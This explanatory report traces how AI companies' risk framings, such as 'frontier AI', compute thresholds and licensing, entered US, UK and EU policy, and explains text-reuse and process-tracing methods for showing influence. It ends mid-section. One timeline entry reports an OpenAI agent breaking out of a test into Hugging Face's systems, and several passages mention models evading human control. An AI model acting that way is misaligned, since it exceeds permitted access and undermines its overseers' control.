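# How AI Company Leaders' Accounts of Risk Entered Government Policy

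## Which ideas, people and documents are involved?

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published a set of policy proposals called the Advanced AI Framework. By the autumn its staff had rewritten the proposals as a draft federal bill and were showing it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

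Since 2023, the heads of leading AI companies have told legislators that the most powerful models could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control, and have proposed government responses. Similar proposals have since appeared in national strategies, executive orders, bills and statutes. It is often hard to tell whether the companies put them there, because academics, campaigners and officials were discussing the same ideas at the same time. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine texts on governing advanced AI: six US state bills, part of a European code, a set of international commitments and one company's proposal. It attributes their similarities to a "complex coevolution between governments and companies", with many of the same people working on several of the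 texts.

Risk framings often pass from one of these documents to another. A risk framing is a way of describing a danger that also suggests who should be regulated, and how. If the danger is that a very capable model teaches an amateur to make a pathogen, the obvious approach is to regulate the handful of companies able to train such a model, and to test it before release. If the danger is mass manipulation, or decisions that violate people's rights, the size of the model matters less, and businesses that merely use AI also become candidates for regulation. Legislators have acted on both kinds of danger. According to CSIS, the US state bills concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and most add loss of control over the AI itself. The European code covers manipulation and fundamental rights as well.

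### Four ideas

Under a licensing rule, a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases a model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publicly argued for such a rule in 2023. It is easy to confuse with a more modest proposal that Anthropic floated in its 2026 framework, which would license the outside evaluators who inspect models but not the developers.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is roughly one addition or multiplication. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, a measure of a machine's speed.) California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, applies above 10²⁶ FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The European Union's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of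 that. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above the higher threshold in May 2026 and around fifteen more between the two.

The third idea is the category "frontier AI". A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models, and a frontier lab is a company that trains them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Where the frontier starts is a matter of choice, so each document defines it differently. SB 53 combines the compute figure with a revenue test of $500 million a year. Anthropic proposed a lower compute figure of 10²⁵ FLOP, together with either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. European legislators chose a different term, "general-purpose AI models".

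A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Companies wrote these policies voluntarily before any statute required them. State legislators often call such a policy a "safety and security protocol". CSIS compared nine texts and found that all of them require companies to write and publish one.

### The people

The most visible people are chief executives, above all Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but also Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They testify, publish essays and meet presidents, but they do not always get what they ask for. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that their warnings in September of that year met political intransigence in Washington.

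Policy staff, lawyers and researchers a level or two below the company leaders do much of the detailed work. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the leaked draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language", in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei said in December that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). His account is weak evidence, because a chief executive has an obvious motive to distance himself from an unpopular draft. But it is a good reason not to assume that Amodei wanted everything Anthropic did, and the same caution applies to the leaders of every other company discussed here.

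Outside the companies, those involved include academics, research centres, advocacy groups and the foundations that fund some of them. A few people were active in more than one jurisdiction. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, backed the Californian bill SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University was vice chair of another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor had commissioned. According to CSIS, many of the same civil society organisations worked on both the European code and the state bills, some of them with money from the same philanthropies. Some of these groups also criticise the labs. The critics of Anthropic's draft quoted by Stanciuc include a lawyer at the research institute LawAI and the general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group.

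Another group can make law or carry it out. In California, State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second. The central figures in the US House of Representatives are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In the Senate they are the Democrats Mark Warner and Adam Schiff and the Republican Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. The main technical body in the federal government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

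### The documents and their force

The same sentence can be a remark or impose a legal duty, depending on where it appears. An executive who testifies to a legislature is forbidden to lie, but the testimony doesn't create a rule that anyone must follow.

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and a group of technology executives signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its text, as quoted in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. In December, six companies agreed to dates for carrying out parts of it, starting with hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec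 31* that companies face no penalty for missing that date.

A national strategy sets out a government's own plans. America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, for example, guides what federal agencies focus on and fund but imposes no duties on developers. An executive order is stronger because it is a US president's instruction to those agencies, but it affects companies only through powers that Congress has already granted, and the next president can cancel it. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, in January 2025, but state legislators continued to use its compute threshold.

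Obernolte and Trahan released their Great American AI Act in June 2026 as a discussion draft, a proposed law not yet formally introduced as a bill, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. In July they introduced one part of it as a bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Most bills get no further than committee. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

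Statutes are legally binding, and in the United States those on frontier models have so far come from states, notably SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Nearly every federal negotiation therefore raises preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws for three years, as the title of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) indicates. None of the three main federal bills in December 2026 would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford called a remarkable shift in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

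The European Union has a code of practice, a type of document with no close American counterpart. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The code spells out measures for meeting these broadly worded duties. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the duties are law either way.

### How ideas travel

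An idea can pass from a company to a government by several routes, and critics of the companies use most of them too.

- Hearings put an executive's words on the public record, where a legislator can pick them up.
- In consultations, officials invite written comments or run drafting groups. The European code came out of a process of this kind, with companies, academics and civil society groups all taking part.
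- Private meetings leave less of a trace. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, noted that Altman met congressional leaders in the same week of June 2026 in which OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law. Independent experts get such meetings as well: IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported plans for a closed-door session for senators with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the researcher Ajeya Cotra.
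- Drafting help means that a company or advocacy group supplies wording for a bill, sometimes because a legislator's office asked for it.
- Staff move between companies and government. Paul Christiano, who had once led work at OpenAI on aligning language models, joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 as its head of AI safety.
- Shared experts, such as Bengio and Bommasani, advise several governments in turn and take their views with them.

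Legislators also borrow from one another. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the frontier provisions of the Great American AI Act closely track the laws and bills of California, New York and Illinois. So an idea that began in a company may have reached Congress through California's legislature, without anyone from the company taking part at the federal stage.

The underlying worry is often regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how this might happen in AI. Fifteen named agenda-setting (influence over which problems get attention), thirteen named advocacy, and ten named the capture of academic research. The counts reflect these experts' concerns and don't measure how often each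 thing happens.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

CSIS covers most of the government actions up to June 2026. For later dates, Tech Policy Press (2026) covers Warner's July bill, Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) covers the FRONTIER Act, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) covers the December deadlines. The American Bazaar (2026) gives the date of Anthropic's June appeal to Congress.

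| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman proposes licensing in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. |
| July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House. |
| July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework. |
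| October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110. |
| November 2023 | Governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit agree the Bletchley Declaration. |
| May 2024 | Leading AI companies sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. |
| June 2024 | The European Union enacts its AI Act. |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047. |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110. |
| June 2025 | Experts publish the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. |
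| July 2025 | Anthropic proposes a transparency framework for legislators to adopt. |
| July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. |
| July 2025 | The White House releases America's AI Action Plan. |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53. |
| December 2025 | Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. |
| December 2025 | New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act. |
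| March 2026 | The White House sends Congress recommendations for a federal AI law. |
| April 2026 | Anthropic gives a restricted group access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. |
| 1 June 2026 | Trump signs an order setting up voluntary government access to models before release. |
| 2 June 2026 | OpenAI publishes its blueprint for a federal framework. |
| 4 June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan release the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. |
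| 10 June 2026 | Anthropic urges Congress not to block state AI laws without a rigorous federal one. |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its agent broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software platform. |
| 21 July 2026 | Warner introduces the Secure AI Development Act. |
| 23 July 2026 | Obernolte introduces the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and technology executives sign the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. |
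| 29 September 2026 | Cruz blocks Warner's request for immediate Senate passage of an AI safety bill. |
| 16 October 2026 | Politico publishes Anthropic's draft bill. |
| 30 November 2026 | Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for standards to keep people in control of AI. |
| Early December 2026 | Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act, which would license advanced models. |
| Early December 2026 | House members release a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies. |
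| 3 December 2026 | The White House task force and company leaders set deadlines under the September commitment. |
| 7 December 2026 | Amodei says he will personally join lobbying on state and federal AI policy. |

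## How can one show that an idea moved from a company into a government document?

Sam Altman asked US senators for a licensing rule in May 2023. In December 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would license advanced models. Altman may have given Schiff the idea, directly or through other people, but Schiff could just as well have got it from an academic or from the way governments already approve new drugs. Comparing dates does very little to show which account is right. An email in which a drafter asks a company for wording can be much stronger evidence. Most of the evidence on AI policy falls between these two in strength.

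### Dates

Dates can rule out a claim that a company was the source of an idea in a government document, because the document may have been written before the company had the idea. But dates are weak evidence that such a claim is true. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies, academics and legislators were all writing about the same problems, so almost any two documents from 2023 can be made to look like cause and effect.

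Publication dates can also hide a real connection, because drafts circulate before publication. A bill introduced a week before Politico published Anthropic's draft could still have drawn on it, since some congressional offices had already seen it.

### Shared wording

Text reuse, meaning wording that two documents share, is better evidence. Two people who describe the same danger independently will rarely choose the same long run of words. To measure the overlap, a program ignores punctuation and capital letters and slides a window five words wide along each document, one word at a time. Each position of the window gives one five-word sequence. Take two invented sentences:

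- Company paper: "developers must publish a safety framework before they release a frontier model"
- Bill: "large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it"

The company's sentence contains eight five-word sequences and the bill's contains six. They have two in common, "developers must publish a safety" and "must publish a safety framework". If S(A) and S(B) are the sets of distinct sequences in the two texts, the usual scores are:

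Jaccard similarity = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| ÷ |S(A) ∪ S(B)| = 2 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.17

Containment = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| ÷ min(|S(A)|, |S(B)|) = 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.33

Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared sequences by the number of distinct sequences in the two texts combined (8 + 6 − 2 = 12). Containment divides it by the number in the shorter text. Broder defined both measures in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, where he called Jaccard similarity "resemblance" and used it to sort 30 million web documents into groups of near-duplicates. His containment can be calculated for either text, but here it is always calculated for the shorter one.

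The choice of score matters a lot when a bill is far longer than the proposals it draws on, as is often the case. If a 20,000-word bill includes all of a 500-word company proposal, the containment score is 1, but the Jaccard similarity is only about 0.025.

A five-word window is a compromise. With a one-word window, as Broder noted, two texts can match completely even though their words are in a different order. With a long window, a small edit removes more matches, because changing one word alters up to five five-word sequences but up to ten ten-word ones.

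### Text reuse in legislation

Political scientists were comparing bills in this way well before AI became a subject of legislation. Many of them use the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed to match genetic material and which tolerates small changes in wording better than counting sequences does. It finds the best-matching passage in two texts by adding points for matching words and subtracting them for mismatches and gaps. A bill that swaps one state's name for another's therefore still scores well.

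Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, applied the algorithm to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. They compared each bill with the 500 most similar ones, which gave about 225 million matched passages. The median score was 18, and only about 43,000 pairs scored above 1,000. They checked the scores against lists of related bills from the National Conference of State Legislatures, a nonpartisan body that supports legislatures. Pairs with high scores were very often on the same list, but most pairs on the same list did not score high. A high score is therefore good evidence that two bills propose similar policy, but a low score is weak evidence that they don't.

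The main technical problem is boilerplate. Bills from different states share phrases such as "Be It Enacted by the Senate and General Assembly", which have nothing to do with policy. Linder and colleagues therefore gave less weight to any match that resembled many other matches.

Much of the research concerns model bills, which are templates that an interest group writes for legislators to adapt. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin estimated in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* that between 1995 and 2013 state legislators derived 10,370 bills from nearly 1,000 leaked proposals by a leading business lobbying group, and that 1,573 of those bills became law. Hertel-Fernandez (2022) found in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* that lawmakers rely on such templates when they lack the time and resources to write their own, especially if they also sympathise with business.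 Copying isn't scandalous in itself, and a developer at the Sunlight Foundation, which tracked state bills, called it "a known tool of the trade" in StateScoop's *Researchers develop new program for tracking influence in state bills*.

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of AI bills. It compares 1,804 bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, 240 of them from Congress and the rest from the states and Washington, D.C., with three model bills. These came from Workday, a human resources software company; the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law; and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which promotes pro-business state legislation. The comparison matches whole sentences of at least ten words instead of five-word sequences, and allows small differences. A bill counts as highly similar if at least ten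 sentences in the model bill have a match of 80% or better.

By that standard, twelve bills matched the Lawyers' Committee's text, nine matched Workday's and four matched ALEC's. One of the twelve, the AI Civil Rights Act, introduced in Congress in September 2024, follows the Committee's December 2023 text almost sentence by sentence but omits the section on data security. The Committee endorsed the bill, so there is little doubt about where the wording came from.

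Pham and colleagues found only 25 matches in 1,804 bills, but that count is weak evidence about the influence of OpenAI or Anthropic, since no frontier lab wrote any of the three model texts. The method would also miss some copying. The researchers checked only the latest version of each bill, so they could not detect copied text that an amendment had already removed. They also cut bills of more than 5,000 words down to the passages around AI keywords.

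*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper on more than 600 bills, also found that copying between states was rare and occurred mostly in definitions. Copying definitions still matters considerably for laws on frontier models, because the definitions determine which companies the laws cover.

All these methods miss paraphrases. *USA Today* and the *Arizona Republic* investigated copied state bills and counted only those scoring at least 80 out of 100 for similarity to a model bill. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *About this report*, another 10,000 or so bills below that score were probably copied, and the method would not flag a bill that took an idea but reworded it. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) proposes that a language-model agent first search for bills by meaning and then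 calculate the similarity scores. That would find more candidates, but matches that depend less on exact wording are weaker evidence of copying, because people also arrive at the same idea separately.

### Why overlap has no direction

Swapping the company's paper and the bill does not change the result of either formula. A high score could therefore mean that the bill's drafter copied the company, that the company copied an early version of the bill, or that both took the wording from a common source. In AI policy, a common source is often the hardest possibility to rule out.

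Some common sources are harmless conventions. Most opioid bills, for example, contain the same standard definition of an opioid, according to the National Press Foundation's *How to Report on "Copycat Legislation," from Abortion to Critical Race Theory*. Others are documents with an agenda. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined official guidance for schools from 35 states and Puerto Rico, and found that some states had reproduced model guidance from TeachAI, a nonprofit, almost word for word. Two of those states' documents would get a high similarity score even if neither state had read the other's. The study counted one state as having adopted another's material only where it acknowledged doing so, as Wisconsin did when it described material as "borrowed from" Washington.

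The common source may itself be a law. Massachusetts's bill S. 2630 reproduces California's text on frontier models, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*. If a phrase in the Massachusetts bill also appears in a company's policy paper, it most likely reached the bill through California's law, and one would then have to find out where California got it. The same problem arises with the British government's definition of frontier AI.

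Even when a model bill exists, similar state laws may not have come from it. A London School of Economics blog post (LSE, 2015) describes work by Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray, who found that state laws on an issue are more alike when there is a model bill on it. But according to the post, legislatures may simply be following a national agenda, in which case both the model bill and the laws came from that agenda.

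### What a group asked for and what it got

In the preference attainment method, a researcher lists what a group wanted on each disputed point before the decision, then checks how many of those points the final text grants. Because the method compares positions rather than wording, it catches ideas that a drafter has reworded. It also counts failed requests, which a search for copied passages tends to overlook.

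The weakness is that groups often get what they want for reasons unrelated to their requests. Suppose a company makes ten requests about a bill and the final text grants seven. If the sponsor's first draft, written before the company made contact, already granted six of those seven, the company can have added at most one. It may also have helped keep the other six in, but the final tally can't show whether it did. Requests also aren't always sincere. A company can ask for more than it expects to get so that it has something to trade away, or endorse a rule that it knows is coming anyway.

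*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of the evidence in public comments on AI, reviews earlier large-scale computational research on federal rules. That research found at best weak associations between what commenters request and what final rules contain. Even when an agency discusses a company's letter at length, it may be explaining why it rejected the request. The paper also describes an analysis by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text.

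Other research finds that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have more effect on final rules than others. Even so, a rule that matches an industry's wishes does not show regulatory capture, a point the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has pressed hardest. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, observe that several generations of scholars have found correlations between official decisions and industry's wishes, but few could show that these were capture. Regulators may have had sound reasons to give weight to certain features of a firm. The public and the industry may also have wanted the same thing, as airlines and passengers both want planes not to collide. Showing capture requires evidence that the industry's own actions moved the rule away from the public interest. Conversely, a company that loses the vote on a bill may still have influenced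 it by weakening it beforehand.

### Process tracing

Process tracing is a method for studying a single case. The researcher lists the rival accounts of how a text came about, works out which documents should exist if each account were true, and looks for documents that only one account predicts.

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four kinds of test, which can be applied to the claim that a company supplied a bill's definition of "frontier model". For the claim to be true, the company must have had the definition before the drafter did. This is a hoop test, and failing it rules out a claim, but many false claims pass. A smoking-gun test can confirm the claim. An email exchange in which the company sends the definition and the drafter replies that it's going into the bill would do so, though many true claims leave no such email. A straw in the wind, such as the company's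 public praise for the bill, makes the claim slightly more likely. A doubly decisive test confirms one account and rules out the alternatives. A complete drafting file that recorded the author of every change might do that, but outsiders rarely see one.

Most evidence falls between these categories, and Collier warns against taking them rigidly. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence has come in, turns them into a matter of degree. Suppose that a researcher starts out undecided, with a probability of 0.5 that the company was the source of a definition. This is the prior. The researcher then finds a memo in which the bill's drafters list the company's paper among the texts they worked from. Suppose that such a memo would turn up with probability 0.6 if the company was the source and 0.1 if it was not. All these numbers are invented. The updated probability,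 called the posterior, is:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.86

The memo raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.86 because it is six times as likely under one account as under the other. For a given starting probability, the change depends only on that ratio. The table repeats this calculation for other invented findings, each time starting from 0.5.

| Finding | Probability if the company was the source | Probability if it was not | Posterior |
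|---|---|---|---|
| Memo that lists the company's paper | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| No such memo, after a full search | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| Shared wording that also appears in a well-known academic paper | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Shared wording that repeats a mistake found only in the company's paper | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

The third row gives numbers for the common-source problem. The bill and the company's paper may match word for word, and a text-reuse program would give them a high score. But if both could have taken the phrase from the same academic paper, the match would be almost as likely had the company played no part, so it barely changes the probability that the phrase came from the company. An oddity that nobody else would have written is much stronger evidence than a long passage of standard language.

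The second row applies only if the search was thorough. The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not Congress, so memos from a congressional office usually stay private. If the chance of seeing the memo were only 0.06 when the company was the source and 0.01 when it was not, failing to find it would lower the probability that the company was the source from 0.5 to 0.49. A lack of documents is often similarly weak evidence about who wrote a federal bill.

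The result also depends on the starting probability. A researcher who began at 0.1, perhaps because many groups were promoting the same definition, would reach only 0.4 after finding the memo. Evidence adds up only when it is independent. A second, unrelated document with a ratio of three to one would raise the 0.86 to about 0.95, but two news stories based on the same leak count as one piece of evidence.

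*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) reworked Fairfield's earlier study of how unequal democracies tax their economic elites, replacing tests like Collier's with explicit probabilities. Nobody can measure such probabilities precisely, and a calculation like this can make a guess look like a finding. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, credits the political scientist Macartan Humphreys with the defence that researchers were already making these judgments, and writing them down lets readers see them. A reader who thinks 0.1 is too low for the innocent explanation can use 0.3 instead, which lowers the result from 0.86 to 0.67.

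The calculation also requires a yes-or-no answer to whether the company was the source. In a 2019 addendum, Collier accepts that rival explanations can be true together. For example, an academic may have supplied the idea, a company may have supplied the wording, and a senator's lawyer may have supplied the number in it.

### Drafts, emails and meeting logs

Direct records come closest to proof. Reporters at Recorded Future News obtained a model bill that Workday had reportedly written and was promoting, and in early 2024 they identified six state bills that resembled it. Pham and colleagues largely reproduced that result by comparing the bills' text, although Connecticut's SB 2 fell short of their similarity threshold and they added a bill from Oklahoma. The leaked document was needed to connect the bills with a company, because the text comparison could show only that they were alike.

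But each type of record supports only a fairly narrow claim. A meeting log shows that two people met, but usually not what they said. An email with suggested wording shows that someone sent it, but it is weak evidence of influence on the law unless the bill later changes in the way suggested. Anthropic's leaked draft is excellent evidence of what its policy staff proposed to Congress, but it doesn't show that Congress adopted any of it. A drafter may also ask a company for language after choosing the policy, in which case the company supplied the words but not the idea. The best record therefore includes the bill before the contact, the message, and the bill afterwards.

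Leaks and disclosures are also a biased sample. Companies that attract journalists and lawsuits leave more public records than those that work quietly, so they can look more influential.

### Common errors

Finding where an idea came from requires tracing it back from its best-known statement to the earliest one that can be found. It is easy to credit an idea to the most famous person who has voiced it, because a chief executive's testimony makes the news and an earlier workshop paper or agency memo does not. Altman's testimony in May 2023, for example, shows that the idea of licensing AI developers existed by then, but not that he or OpenAI came up with it.

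Counting only the proposals that succeeded is another mistake. Of the bills that Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin traced to business proposals, about 15% became law. Someone who studied only the statutes would have missed the rest, and could not have told whether a lobby usually succeeded or just made many attempts. They would also have missed the cases where a company succeeded by blocking a bill.

Finally, saying that a company wanted a policy can obscure disagreement within the company. Amodei, for example, said that Anthropic's draft bill went further than he had asked. If a future law resembles the draft but not the framework behind it, the staff will have gotten what they wanted, but it will be unclear whether Amodei, their chief executive, did.

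## How did “frontier AI” become a government term?

In April 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding. By September his government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. That summer, 24 researchers had proposed "frontier AI" as a category for regulators, and four companies had started an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum.

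### Early uses

The phrase "frontier AI" is older than the policy debate. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the phrase's history, traces the first clear uses in news and academic databases to 2018, several of them in Chinese sources. In March of that year, China Daily reported that China's science minister, Wan Gang, wanted to train people to tackle "frontier AI-related science issues". The earliest academic articles to use the phrase came out in 2019, had Chinese authors, and dealt with medicine and finance.

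"Frontier" in these texts just means advanced. The medical article called for special ethical guidelines for uses of AI in medicine, not for a class of unusually capable models. "Frontier" is also a common English translation of a Chinese word for the cutting edge, so people who used "frontier AI" in 2023 may not have got it from any of these sources.

### The July 2023 paper

The regulatory meaning dates from 6 July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) used "frontier AI" to mean very capable foundation models which "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive personalised disinformation, carrying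 out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control.

The word "could" was deliberate, because many of the proposed rules would apply before anyone knew whether a model had such abilities. Anderljung and colleagues thought the models then on the market did not appear to have them, but that regulators should assume the next generation might.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" gave three reasons for regulating frontier models separately. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and models can spread quickly through theft or open release. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and a means of enforcement, with licensing as one option. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts examine it, use the findings to decide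 whether to release it, and keep monitoring it for new dangers afterwards.

Eight of the 24 authors listed an AI company among their affiliations: four listed OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm. A ninth had worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. The rest came from universities, think tanks, research centres and a law firm. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research centre, also had four authors.

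By that count, the paper was mostly the work of outsiders. But its notes on contributions credit three people in particular with writing, research, convening and setting the direction: Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI. So OpenAI's staff contributed much more than their four names out of 24 suggest. They were researchers, though, and no chief executive is listed as an author. The paper also states that authorship does not imply that a person or their employer endorses every claim.

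A few days later, on 10 July according to Making Science Public, GovAI published a summary on its website, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, all from GovAI. They changed the definition slightly, replacing "could possess" dangerous capabilities with "could have" and "pose severe risks to" with "severely threaten". They wrote that training a frontier model was likely to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so regulation would probably affect only a "handful of well-resourced companies". They also warned that the involvement of company staff might bias the paper, called suspicion of this "healthy", and listed regulatory capture among the open questions.

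The term reached Washington the same month. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, concentrated on "frontier" systems in its advice to the White House, *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”* (2023), dated 20 July. Anderljung and another of the paper's authors, Tim Fist, were affiliated with CNAS.

### The companies' definition

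On 26 July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint statement, published as OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), defined frontier models as large machine-learning models that handle many kinds of task and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The definition helped determine which companies could join. The four companies didn't propose it as the scope of a law, but one of the Forum's stated aims was to share knowledge with policymakers. The statement quotes one chief executive, Amodei, who said the Forum would help to coordinate best practices and share safety research.

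This definition does not mention danger, so it would include a harmless model that was more capable than any before it and exclude a dangerous one that a rival had already matched. Taken literally, it also excludes every model already on the market, since none can exceed the best existing model. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made roughly this complaint in July, calling "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models out of regulation (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*).

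### Where the British taskforce got its wording

UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement, says the taskforce was originally meant to help Britain adopt the next generation of safe AI. The Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), published on the day of the renaming, explains the new name by citing the "potentially significant frontier risks", such as cyberattacks and biological threats, that come with more capable systems, but it does not define frontier AI. The government's announcement defined the term, and UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023) reproduced the definition.

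That 20-word definition, from "highly capable foundation models" to "public safety and global security", appears word for word in GovAI's post. All 16 of its five-word sequences therefore match, and the Jaccard similarity and containment between the two definitions are both 1.

The table gives the results for this and other pairs of definitions, with hyphenated words counted as one.

| Government text | Earlier text | Longest shared run | Shared five-word sequences |
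|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce, September 2023 | GovAI's post | 20 words | 16 |
| Taskforce, September 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues, introduction | 5 words | 1 |
| Taskforce, September 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues, abstract | 4 words | 0 |
| Bletchley summit, September 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | 7 words | 3 |
| Bletchley summit, September 2023 | GovAI's post | 2 words | 0 |

The dates indicate that the wording passed from GovAI to the government, which the overlap alone could not show. GovAI's post came out about two months before the renaming, and it uses the taskforce's old name in discussing how the proposed rules would fit into the taskforce's work. The post's wording is also plainly a revision of the paper's. It is very hard to believe that a civil servant arrived at the same 20 words independently. The drafter either copied the post or used some other text from the same people,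 such as a briefing.

The nearest source of the taskforce's definition is therefore a research centre, not a company executive. That doesn't make the idea independent of the companies, because GovAI's staff were summarising a paper they had written with OpenAI staff. It is unclear how the wording reached the government. Divya Siddarth, who co-wrote the paper, was about to join the taskforce on secondment, but the role was to work on evaluating social effects, and nothing connects Siddarth with the announcement.

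The ministerial statement of 19 September refers to systems that could pose significant "risks to public safety and global security". The paper's introduction contains that whole phrase, while GovAI's post contains only "public safety and global security". Someone in the department may have read the paper as well, although such an ordinary phrase is weak evidence of that.

### The summit changed the definition

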